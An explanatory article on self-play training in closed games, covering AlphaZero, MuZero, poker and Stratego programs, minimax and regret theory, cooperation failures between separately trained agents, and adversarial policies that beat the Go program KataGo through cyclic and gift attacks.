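# Self-play in closed games and rehearsal against opponents who adapt

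## What self-play is and why it worked in Go, chess and poker

Self-play trains a system by having it play against current or past versions of itself. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a checkers program that learned partly by playing itself, and in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, used the same method to bring a backgammon program to the level of human experts, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) recounts. Between 2016 and 2019 researchers combined self-play with large neural networks and large amounts of computing power, producing programs stronger than any human player of Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Poker programs reached the same level in those years. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists further successes in video games. Several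 of these programs beat the best players alive without ever having seen a human game, which raises the more general question of when practice against oneself prepares a player for other opponents.

A policy, also called a strategy in games, is a rule that specifies what to do in each situation, or the probability of doing each thing. Rehearsal is any practice of a plan before the real contest, whether by self-play, by simulation or in an exercise. Chess is a closed game because its rules, legal moves and winning condition are fixed and fully known. A price war between two supermarkets is an open-world contest because either side can invent a move (a loyalty card, a lawsuit), get the rules changed, or bring in a supplier or regulator who wasn't involved at the start. An adaptive opponent is one who changes behaviour after seeing what the other side does. Opponents can also adapt in closed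 games, but only within the legal moves, as when a chess player studies a rival's openings.

### The training loop

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, by training a network to predict experts' moves in human games and then refining it through self-play. The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started it from random moves and gave it only the rules. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) then applied nearly the same procedure, a loop of four steps, to chess and shogi as well as Go, under the name AlphaZero.

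1. A neural network takes in a board position and puts out a probability for each move, written *p*, and a single number *v*, its estimate of how the game will end for the player to move. At the outset the network's parameters are random, so both outputs are worthless.
2. Before each move the program searches. It runs 800 simulations, each of which follows a line of play forward from the current position, with a preference for moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that earlier simulations have seldom tried. The share of simulations that went through each move gives a second set of probabilities, *π*. Suppose the network gave a knight move 10%, and 400 of the 800 simulations went through it because the positions behind it looked good. The search then gives it 50%.
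3. The program picks moves for both sides from *π* until the game ends. The rules score the result *z* as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win, and every position in the game gets that result as its label, seen from the side of the player to move.
4. Training adjusts the network so that *v* moves closer to *z* and *p* moves closer to *π*. The improved network then guides the search in the next games.

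The quantity that training makes as small as possible is

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π*ᵀ log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

where *θ* stands for the network's parameters. The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Two things allow a program that starts with no knowledge of good play to keep improving by playing only against itself. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, which gives the network stronger play to learn from. The rules also determine the result of each game, so the result is correct however badly both sides played.

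In *Competitive Self Play*, OpenAI trained simulated robots to wrestle, block and kick balls against one another. It argued that self-play keeps the difficulty right at every stage because the opponent improves at the same rate as the learner. The robots learned to tackle, duck and feint from a reward that eventually counted only wins and losses. But robots that had trained together developed policies tailored to each other and failed against new opponents with different characteristics, so practice with a single partner can be too narrow even when the rules never change. OpenAI dealt with this by drawing each robot's opponents from several policies trained in parallel and from earlier stages of training.

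In Go and chess, programs trained by self-play won by wide margins. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained on 29 million games over 40 days, won 89 to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi and 21 million of Go, according to the 2017 paper. In the final evaluation, reported in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 world champion chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91.2% of its games against the champion shogi program Elmo and 61% against AlphaGo Zero.

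Silver and colleagues trained a second Go network, with the same design as the self-taught one, on expert human games. It predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours of training and finished far ahead. A Go program can therefore be much better at beating people even if it is worse at predicting their moves. This is possible because Go is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, so a move that holds up against the best reply holds up at least as well against every worse one. It would be a mistake to apply this finding to contests where success depends on what particular people will do.

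### What changes when cards are hidden

In Go both players see everything. In Texas hold'em each player holds two private cards, and this changes what a good move even is.

In poker, whether to bet a weak hand depends on how often the same player would bet a strong one. Suppose a player bets $100 into a $100 pot on the last round. The opponent must pay $100 for a chance to win $200. If a fraction *b* of such bets are bluffs, calling earns on average 200*b* − 100(1 − *b*) dollars, which is zero when *b* is one third. If the player bluffs more often than that, the opponent does best to call every time, and if the player bluffs less often, the opponent does best to fold every time. The player therefore has to choose betting frequencies for all hands together, because no move is best for the weak hand considered alone.

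AlphaZero's kind of search does not suit this situation because the program does not know which position it is searching from. The opponent's likely cards depend on how the opponent would have played each possible hand so far. The most successful poker programs reformulate the game in terms of public information, which every player can see, and work out play for all the possible private hands together. This is feasible in hold'em because there are 1,326 two-card hands. In January 2017, Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player no-limit hold'em, according to Quanta Magazine. Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built the program.

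That reformulation requires more computation as the amount of hidden information grows, which for years kept programs from mastering Stratego. In this board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. An industrial project that lasted several years and cost millions of dollars failed to surpass the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a program called Ataraxos that surpassed them and cost a few thousand dollars to train.

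Ataraxos learned from 163 million games against itself. In games with hidden information, plain self-play tends to cycle. More bluffing leads to more calling, which makes bluffing unprofitable, so the policy swings back. Sokota and colleagues reduce these swings by pulling the policy towards random play, strongly at first, then gradually weakening the pull and shrinking the updates together. When they weakened the pull too fast, the program improved quickly, then lost its randomness and often became easy to exploit. A separate belief network learned from the finished self-play games to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. During a match, Ataraxos uses this network to generate many guesses of the full board, plays each candidate move forward under each guess, and shifts its policy towards the moves that did well.

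Both the guesses and the simulated replies come from self-play, so Ataraxos in effect treats every opponent as another Ataraxos. But its developers trained the belief network in a way meant to help it handle positions that only a very different player, such as a human, would reach. They tested Ataraxos against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, in 20 games over three weeks. They told him that the program would not adapt to him, gave him time between games to prepare, and paid him extra for every win and draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It then played 40 demonstration games against attendees at the 2025 world championship and won 38.

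This is about as good as evidence for self-play gets, because the side that could not adapt easily beat the side that could. An opponent's ability to adapt is therefore not enough to defeat a rehearsed policy. But Niemeijer could adapt only by moving Stratego pieces, and he had twenty games to find a weakness. A program built to look for weaknesses can play millions, and strong Go programs have lost to such programs.

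### The conditions these successes shared

Go, chess, poker and Stratego differ a good deal, and so do the programs that mastered them. Their similarities lie mostly in the setting.

1. The rules were exact. AlphaZero had perfect knowledge of them and used them inside its search to work out the next position, to recognise the end of a game and to score it. Ataraxos trained in a simulator that reproduced even the fussy tournament rule against endless chasing of a piece.
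2. The set of moves was fixed. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each way of moving a piece from a square, and its Go network has 362. No opponent could make a move for which the program had no output.
3. Restarts were free and unlimited. A lost game cost a little electricity, and the next one began from a clean board. The Ataraxos simulator could also jump back to a chosen position in the middle of a game and try something else.
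4. The result was unambiguous. A win is a win, and nobody has to decide afterwards whether it was worth having. The engineers of a self-driving car have no such score to hand, because they must weigh speed, law and the value of human life against one another.
5. The opponent's aim was known. In a two-player zero-sum game the opponent wants exactly what the player wants to prevent, so a copy of the player, sitting on the other side, has the right motive. A rival firm may want profit, market share, revenge or a quiet life.
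6. Nothing outside the game changed. Millions of practice games left the rules, the board and the future opponents as they were, and no third party took an interest in the outcome.

Researchers saw the importance of simulation early. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student in robotics at Berkeley, told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that all the celebrated results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". The Ataraxos work made self-play effective with far more hidden information, but the method still needs a simulator. Sokota and colleagues close by offering it for problems that allow "fast, accurate simulators".

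The trained programs are also narrower than the method that produced them. DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In their 2018 account, Silver and colleagues described systems that master one skill but often fail on slightly modified tasks as a major challenge for the field. Retraining from scratch works if the new game's rules are provided and there is time for tens of millions of practice rounds, but a player who meets a changed rule halfway through a contest has neither the rules nor the time.

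### Doing without the rules

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, seems to remove the need for exact rules. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules inside the search with a model that the program learns. The model predicts only what planning needs: how good a situation is, which action looks best, and what immediate reward an action brings. It does not have to reproduce the board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, did slightly better at Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari video games. The paper does not cover poker or other games with hidden information.

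MuZero still depended on the real rules outside its search. It learned its model from games in the true environment, where those rules determined what followed each move and who won. At the current position, the program could also query the environment for the legal moves. It needed a great deal of this experience. The main Atari results took 20 billion frames per training run, which is more than ten years of continuous play at sixty frames a second. A version trained on only 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play, reached a median score of 731% of the human level, compared with 2,041% for the full version.

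The quality of MuZero's learned model varied with the game. In Go, longer searches improved MuZero's play as much as they improved AlphaZero's with the real rules, even when each search took a hundred times longer than in training. In the Atari games, the benefit was small and levelled off at about 100 simulations per move. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this was probably because the model was less accurate there. A related weakness is that the model learns from games played under one policy, while planning searches for a better one. *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) therefore tests how well a model from one stage of training can evaluate the same program's policy from another stage. If the model misjudges policies better than the current one, this limits how much planning with it can improve play.

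AlphaZero rules out illegal moves throughout its search. MuZero does so only at the current position, and deeper in the search it relies on its network having learned not to predict actions that never occurred in training. This is harmless in chess, because with enough practice the moves that never occur are the illegal ones. In an open-world contest, a possible move that nobody made in rehearsal would be just as absent from the data as an impossible one, and a planner like MuZero would tend to ignore both.

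MuZero therefore relaxes the first condition by relying more on the third. A player can do without a rulebook if it can practice in the real contest as often as it needs to and losing does no harm. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) hoped that MuZero would help in robotics and industrial systems, where the rules are unknown but a machine can be run repeatedly. An election, a lawsuit or a war doesn't allow such practice, so the planner has to rehearse in a substitute. How well the policy transfers depends on which of the six conditions the real contest lacks. Each of the later checks removes one of these conditions.

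## What a self-play strategy guarantees, and in which games

Ataraxos beat a champion who had three weeks to look for its weaknesses, but that result covers only one opponent. Anyone relying on a rehearsed policy needs to know how it will do against players it has never faced. In two-player zero-sum games, a theorem provides this guarantee before the first match, but most other games have no such theorem, so the first step in checking a rehearsed plan is to find out which kind of game it is for.

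### A game with two routes

An attacker can come by a northern route, N, or a southern route, S. The defender can guard only one of them, and both sides choose in secret. The attacker's gain, which is also the defender's loss, depends on the two choices:

| | Defender guards N | Defender guards S |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes N | 0 | 4 |
| Attacker takes S | 2 | 0 |

An attacker who always takes the same route earns nothing once the defender notices, so the attacker has to choose at random. Let *p* be the probability of taking N. If the defender guards N, the attacker earns 2(1 − *p*) on average. If the defender guards S, the attacker earns 4*p*. The attacker doesn't know which route will be guarded, so they want to make the smaller of these two amounts as large as possible. The first amount falls as *p* rises and the second grows, so the smaller one is largest when they are equal, at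 *p* = 1/3. The attacker then earns 4/3 on average, whichever route the defender guards.

The defender can do the same calculation. If the defender guards N with probability *q*, an attack on N earns 4(1 − *q*) and an attack on S earns 2*q*. The two amounts are equal at *q* = 2/3, and the attacker again gets 4/3.

The attacker can therefore secure at least 4/3, and the defender can hold the attacker to at most 4/3. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts coincide in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. This is the minimax theorem, which Moon (2026), in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*, states as

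*v* = max over *x* of min over *y* of *x*ᵀ*Ay* = min over *y* of max over *x* of *x*ᵀ*Ay*

where *A* is the table of payoffs, *x* the attacker's probabilities and *y* the defender's. In the first expression the attacker commits to a mix and the defender picks the most damaging reply. In the second the defender commits first. Because the two are equal, a player loses nothing by letting the opponent know the mix in advance. The number *v* is the minimax value, the average result a player can secure whatever the opponent does. A pair of policies that achieves it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

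The defender guards N more heavily because it is the richer route, so the attacker takes it only one time in three. If an unguarded N were worth 6 instead of 4, the attacker should take it even less often, one time in four.

The attacker's calculation used only the list of moves available to the defender. The 4/3 therefore holds against a brilliant defender, a careless one, and one who has read the attacker's plan, including the one third. The attacker has to keep only the actual random draw secret. Brown and Sandholm point out in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that an equilibrium player therefore never loses on average in a game where neither side has a built-in advantage, or where the players take turns on each side. They add that the programs that reached superhuman level in checkers, chess, Go and two-player poker all came from attempts to approximate an equilibrium rather than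 to find a particular opponent's weaknesses.

The guarantee depends on the table of payoffs, and if someone opens a third route, the 4/3 no longer follows. It is also an average, and when both sides play the equilibrium, the attacker gains nothing in four attacks out of nine. Bad luck evens out over a thousand hands of poker, but someone who will attack only once should look at the whole spread of outcomes.

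### Safe play and profitable play

Suppose the defender always guards N. The equilibrium attacker, who takes N one third of the time, still earns 4/3 and so gains nothing from the defender's mistake. The best response, the policy that does best against this particular defender, is to take S every time and earn 2. In larger games the equilibrium player does gain from some mistakes, because opponents have many more ways to go wrong. Brown and Sandholm note that even tying with an equilibrium player can be difficult in a complex game.

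An attacker can start with the equilibrium strategy and switch to always attacking S once the defender's habit of guarding N is clear, but the switch makes the attacker predictable. Each successful attack on S earns 2/3 more than the equilibrium. If the defender moves the guard to S, the next attack earns 0, which is 4/3 less than the equilibrium and cancels the extra profit from two successful attacks. The defender might even have guarded N for a while to encourage the switch.

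The usual measure of this danger is exploitability, which is how far a policy's expected payoff falls below the minimax value against the opponent best suited to beat it. Always attacking S has an exploitability of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin between the routes guarantees an expected payoff of only 1, so its exploitability is 1/3. The equilibrium mix has an exploitability of zero.

The forgone profit can be large. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a program to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent, and had it practise against a set of deliberately flawed players. They tested it in Leduc hold'em, a much simplified form of poker. Against flawed players it won about 1.0 big blinds (the standard betting unit) per hand, compared with 0.5 for a similar program that had learned only from self-play and ignored earlier hands. The gains extended to flawed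 players it had not practised against, and Murgoci and colleagues report no loss of performance against equilibrium opponents. However, the flawed players never changed their style, so the results indicate how much safe play gives up but not how the program would do against someone who feigned a weakness.

### Why plain self-play can go round in circles

A person can solve the two-route game by hand, but poker needs practice. The obvious way to practise is for each side to switch to the best response to the other's last move, but the players can then go in circles forever without learning to mix. Suppose both start at N. The attacker moves to S to avoid the guard, the defender follows, the attacker returns to N, and the defender follows again, which puts both back where they started.

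The developers of Ataraxos had to damp such cycling. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that it can leave a program with a maximally exploitable policy.

Average regret measures this problem. It is how much more a player would have earned per round by using the best single fixed policy, chosen in hindsight, against the same sequence of opposing moves. If both players update at the same moment, the attacker earns 0, 2, 0 and 4 in the two-route cycle, an average of 1.5 per round. The guard stood at S half the time, so always taking N would have earned 2 per round. The attacker's average regret is therefore 0.5, and it never shrinks, however long the cycle runs.

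In a two-player zero-sum game, if self-play brings each player's average regret down to at most *e*, the players' average policies form a 2*e*-equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain more than 2*e* by deviating alone. The proof uses *u*, the attacker's average gain over all the practice rounds.

1. The attacker's regret is at most *e*, so no fixed attack would have earned more than *u* + *e* against the defences that occurred. Facing those defences in turn comes to the same thing, on average, as facing the defender's average policy. So no attacker earns more than *u* + *e* against that average policy.
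2. The defender's regret is at most *e*, so by the same reasoning no defence holds the attacker's average policy below *u* − *e*.
3. When the two average policies meet, the attacker's gain must lie between *u* − *e* and *u* + *e*. A player who deviates can move it at most from one end of that range to the other, a distance of 2*e*.

The attacker's average policy therefore also secures at least *v* − 2*e* against any defender, including those who took no part in the practice. If practice in the two-route game brings both regrets down to 0.01, the average policy guarantees the attacker at least 4/3 − 0.02. The guarantee covers only the average of all the policies played during practice, so the last one may still be poor.

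The third step works only because both players' regrets bound the same number, *u*. In a game where each player has a separate score, the defender's low regret doesn't set a lower bound on the attacker's score.

### Making regret shrink

The oldest remedy for the cycle is fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's average behaviour so far rather than to the latest move alone. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in zero-sum games the players' averages converge to the set of equilibria. Lloyd Shapley found a non-zero-sum game in which they do not. Moon shows that even in zero-sum games the averages can keep moving among several equilibria. This does not weaken the guarantee, because each equilibrium secures the same value.

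Poker programs mostly use counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, introduced the method in 2007. The program tracks regret separately for every situation a player can recognise, such as holding a pair of nines after the opponent has raised, rather than for the whole policy at once. In each round of practice, it calculates how much better or worse each available action would have done in that situation than its current strategy. It weights this difference by the chance that the cards and the opponent's play would have led to the situation if the player had tried to reach it, then adds the result to the action's running total. In the next round, it chooses among the actions with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals.

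The two-route game has one situation and two actions. The attacker takes N and meets the guard. S would have earned 2 more, so the totals are 2 for S and 0 for N, and the attacker takes S next. The guard is now at S, and N would have earned 4 more. The totals become 4 for N and 2 for S, so the attacker takes N with probability two thirds. Keeping the old totals prevents the player from switching entirely to the latest best response.

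Zinkevich and colleagues proved that the separate regrets together limit the regret of the whole policy, and that this limit shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. They applied the method to two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and nearly 10¹⁸ game states. That was too many, so they grouped similar hands, which left about 1.6 trillion states. They ran two billion rounds in less than 14 days on four processors. The strongest possible opponent in the reduced game could then win only 2.2 thousandths of a small bet per hand from the policy, compared with 750 thousandths from a player who folds every hand.

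This figure covers only opponents who also play the reduced game. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute exploitability in full hold'em, and they warn that an opponent who distinguishes between situations the program treats as the same might still beat it. According to *SpinGPT* (2025), the program Cepheus had computed a near-perfect equilibrium for full two-player limit hold'em by 2015. In most contests of practical interest, the rehearsal is still a simplified version of the real contest, and a proof about that version does not cover anything it leaves out.

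Rudolph and colleagues tested whether self-play needs this machinery. They wrote software that computes exploitability exactly for five games with hidden information: a version of liar's dice, and four versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. They then did about 7,000 training runs with seven algorithms. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's probabilities step by step towards actions that earn more. The others included representatives of fictitious play, CFR and double oracle, a method that repeatedly adds best responses to a collection of policies.

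The general-purpose methods did best. They usually reached lower exploitability, and they also matched or beat the others head to head. In phantom tic-tac-toe, one of the hidden-move games, a policy-gradient method called magnetic mirror descent earned on average 0.30 per game against the fictitious-play program, where a win counts 1. At each update it chooses the policy *π* that maximises

E[*q*] − *α* KL(*π*, *ρ*) − (1/*η*) KL(*π*, *π*ₜ)

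Here E[*q*] is the expected return, *ρ* is a reference policy such as uniformly random play, *π*ₜ is the current policy, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The second term pulls the policy towards randomness and the third keeps each step small. The same two constraints kept Ataraxos from cycling. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers dismissed such methods because they had set the pull towards randomness too weak.

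The paper acknowledges limits to this result: four of the five games resemble one another, each rival family had only one representative, and longer training might have changed the order. Still, the study weakens the blanket claim that plain self-play fails when information is hidden. CFR comes with a proof that its average policy approaches an equilibrium if practice goes on long enough. For a neural network trained by policy gradients, the assurance in this study came instead from measuring the finished policy against its worst-case opponent, which took only about a minute per policy because the games were small. A planner has neither form of assurance if the game is too large for that measurement and the method has no proof.

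### More players, or interests that partly coincide

Two drivers approach each other on a road with no markings. If both keep left or both keep right, they pass safely and each scores 1. If they choose differently, they crash and each scores −1. This is a general-sum game because the players' interests coincide, in this case entirely. "Both left" and "both right" are Nash equilibria.

A program that learns to drive against a copy of itself may settle on the left in one training run and on the right in another. Both runs end with no crashes and no regret. But if drivers from the two runs meet on the same road, they collide every time, even though each follows an equilibrium policy.

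This cannot happen in a two-player zero-sum game. If the game has several equilibria, an attacker's policy from any one of them forms an equilibrium with a defender's policy from any other, so it doesn't matter that the two players rehearsed separately. The drivers' game lacks this property. The most a driver can guarantee against every possible partner is an average payoff of 0, by tossing a coin, which leads to a crash half the time.

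Adding a player breaks the guarantee even if gains and losses still sum to zero. Brown and Sandholm point out that a dummy player can turn any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game. In the driving game, the dummy could be a bystander who pays the drivers whatever they win and collects whatever they lose. The total is then always zero, but the drivers still face the same problem.

They also give an example in which every player has a choice to make. In the Lemonade Stand Game, each player picks a spot on the shore of a round island and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many of them, and players who each work out their own are unlikely to end up evenly spaced. Gibson (2013) also mentions, in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, that equilibrium covers only one player's deviation at a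 time. If two opponents deviate together, the third player may do worse than expected without making a mistake.

Gibson proved that, under certain conditions, CFR still learns to avoid strictly dominated policies, those for which some alternative does better whatever the other players do. It also learns to avoid policies that become dominated once those are ruled out. This guarantee is weak. In the driving game, it rules out neither side of the road, since either is right if the other driver chooses it. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018) makes the same point about full Texas hold'em, where only a very small fraction of actions are dominated. It also reports that CFR reached an approximate equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a toy game with a handful of cards, but not in the somewhat larger Leduc hold'em.

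### Pluribus wins without a guarantee

Poker programs have done well in games with three or more players despite the lack of a theorem. Gibson's own CFR program won the three-player events at the 2012 Annual Computer Poker Competition. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm presented Pluribus, which plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They dropped equilibrium as the goal, on the grounds that nobody knew whether playing one would be wise with six players, and aimed to beat strong humans consistently.

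Pluribus learned a rough policy for the whole game by playing against copies of itself with a form of CFR, starting from random play and using no data from human games. Training took eight days on one 64-core server, and Brown and Sandholm put the cost of renting that much computing at about $144. During a match, the program follows the rough policy in the first betting round, then searches for a better one for each situation it faces. It doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits.

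Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the main test of Pluribus ran for 12 days and 10,000 hands. Pluribus played five humans at a time from a pool of 15 professionals, each of whom had won at least $1 million in tournaments. It made money, though at a lower rate than the two-player programs Libratus and DeepStack. One top professional finished roughly even with it, according to *SpinGPT*.

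So a self-play policy can beat experts in a game where no theorem guarantees it will, and it would be wrong to reject a rehearsed plan merely because the contest has more than two sides. But the evidence for Pluribus comes from a sample of opponents, whereas an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game has a proof that covers every opponent. Fifteen professionals, each playing to win money for themselves, are a demanding sample, but their results don't show how Pluribus would do against five players who had agreed to make it lose.

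Multiplayer poker may also suit self-play unusually well. Players often fold early, leaving two to compete for a fixed pot, which is close to the two-player zero-sum case. Poker offers far less room for alliances than the board game Diplomacy, where players have to negotiate them.

### A negotiation game with human partners

The driving game suggests that self-play should do worst where players need each other's cooperation. Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) tested this in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* with a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players see the same small collection of books, hats and balls, but each has a private list of the items' values. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits a claim. Both score if the claims are compatible, and otherwise both get nothing.

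The design let the researchers vary only how far the players' interests coincide. If *X* is the value of one player's items and *Y* the value of the other's, the first player's reward is *X* + *λY*. With *λ* = 0, each player cares only about their own items but both still need a deal, so the game is semi-competitive. With *λ* = 1 the game is fully cooperative, and with *λ* = −1 it is zero-sum.

Two copies of the language model GPT-3.5 played 500 games per round. The researchers kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model further on those, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. They then had crowd workers play with the models and collected 1,175 dialogues in all.

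| | Semi-competitive, before | Semi-competitive, after | Cooperative, before | Cooperative, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score with a copy | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 12.1 |
| Average score with a human | 0.8 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Games with a human that ended in a deal | 13.3% | 76.5% | 32.7% | 64.0% |

Most of the improvement carried over to people, which the driving game gives little reason to expect. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for the copies to develop private habits. They also suggest that a model trained on text by many people may behave more like a varied population than a single player practising with itself.

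The model learned fairly elementary skills, though. Before training it often invented items or contradicted its own offers, and afterwards it rarely did. Almost all the gain came from completing more deals. In semi-competitive games with humans that ended in a deal, scores did not trend upward over the rounds of training. Even after training, only 49% of semi-competitive games and 38% of cooperative games with humans ended in a split that neither side could improve without hurting the other. GPT-4, a stronger model, scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing with itself without this training, so much of the training may have taught GPT-3.5 to follow instructions that a better model would have followed anyway.

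Scores with copies could also hide a decline in play with humans. In one variant, the model first learned from semi-competitive games that GPT-4 had played with itself, then went through three rounds of self-play. Between the second and third rounds, its score with a copy fell only from 5.8 to 5.6, while its score with humans fell from 5.8 to 3.6.

Self-play did worst in the zero-sum version, although zero-sum games are the ones where it has a guarantee. Copies of the model learned to reach deals with each other, but about 95% of games in preliminary trials with humans ended without a deal, and tests against GPT-4 showed no improvement. The model had learned to submit the items the *other* player should receive. When two copies both do this, their claims are compatible, but the model's claims don't match those of a human who fills in the form as instructed.

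Imitating one's own above-average games does not drive regret towards zero, so the theorem never applied to this training. The missed deals were not defeats in the minimax sense either, since neither side can guarantee itself more than zero in this version, which it can do by, for instance, claiming every item. But the players had the same problem as the two drivers, because a habit that worked perfectly between copies was useless with anyone who had not practised it.

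## Finding moves the rehearsal never met

The minimax guarantee applies to Go in principle, but nobody can measure how close a self-play program comes to it. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many for an exact calculation of exploitability.

A program that plays itself also practices only on the positions its own play leads to. If the network wrongly rates a plan as hopeless, the search gives it few simulations, neither copy tries it, and the training data never contains the games that would correct the mistake. More practice does not necessarily help. By July 2026 volunteers had contributed 95 million training games to KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, and almost all were between players with the same habits.

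An opponent can therefore follow every rule and still make moves the rehearsal never covered. The most thorough evidence of how much damage this does comes from attacks on KataGo.

### An opponent trained only to beat KataGo

David Wu, KataGo's developer, named it after kata, the karate forms practised without an opponent, as he explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI, and the Logic of Programming* (2026). KataGo learns much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tried to beat it with an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well in general.

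The attackers froze KataGo, so that it stopped learning, and trained a new network by AlphaZero's method with two changes. First, the new network played against KataGo instead of itself, and it learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it. Second, when its search looked ahead to KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's network instead of assuming that KataGo would play as it did. The attackers could get the output of KataGo's network for any position but could not read its weights. Because an untrained network learns little from losing every game, they started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

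The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It won by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped these early passes. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program, so the researchers trained another, which exploited a different weakness.

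In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. The second adversary lets KataGo surround one of its small groups with a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, as even an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere. It often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before it loses the whole ring. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls this the cyclic attack.

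Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the cyclic adversary. At ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Deeper search helps somewhat, but the network that guides it also misjudges the ring.

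Other programs were vulnerable too. Wang and colleagues report that another group, Timbers and colleagues, attacked a private replica of AlphaZero at about the same time as their own work and beat it in 65% of games at 800 visits. The cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against another, ELF OpenGo, without training against either. Those rates are low, but the adversary loses to human amateurs, and an ordinary player that weak would have no chance against either program.

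People were much better at transferring the attack. One of the paper's authors, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then used the method without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since beaten ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai with cyclic attacks.

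They played unaided but had needed help to find the weakness. Professionals and enthusiasts had studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited it in this way before their adversary did. A long record against strong opponents is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no such weakness, especially if those opponents all try to play well in the usual sense.

### Three attempts to repair it

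The cyclic attack looks easy to fix, because people can explain it to a novice in minutes and the attacker can make only legal Go moves. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each repaired program.

Wu had already begun repairing KataGo. Since December 2022, a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, had started from hand-built positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary stopped winning. Tseng and colleagues then trained it further against the repaired program, and by their summary its win rate rose from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defence. They don't say how much search was allowed for that figure, and their detailed results are lower, with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. After Wu added positions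 from the new attacks, Tseng's team trained another adversary, which won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

They also found a weakness unrelated to rings, starting from an early version of the adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The new adversary sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops KataGo from capturing back. KataGo had trained with that rule and receives the forbidden moves as an input. This gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, although this network needs only 64 visits to play better than any human.

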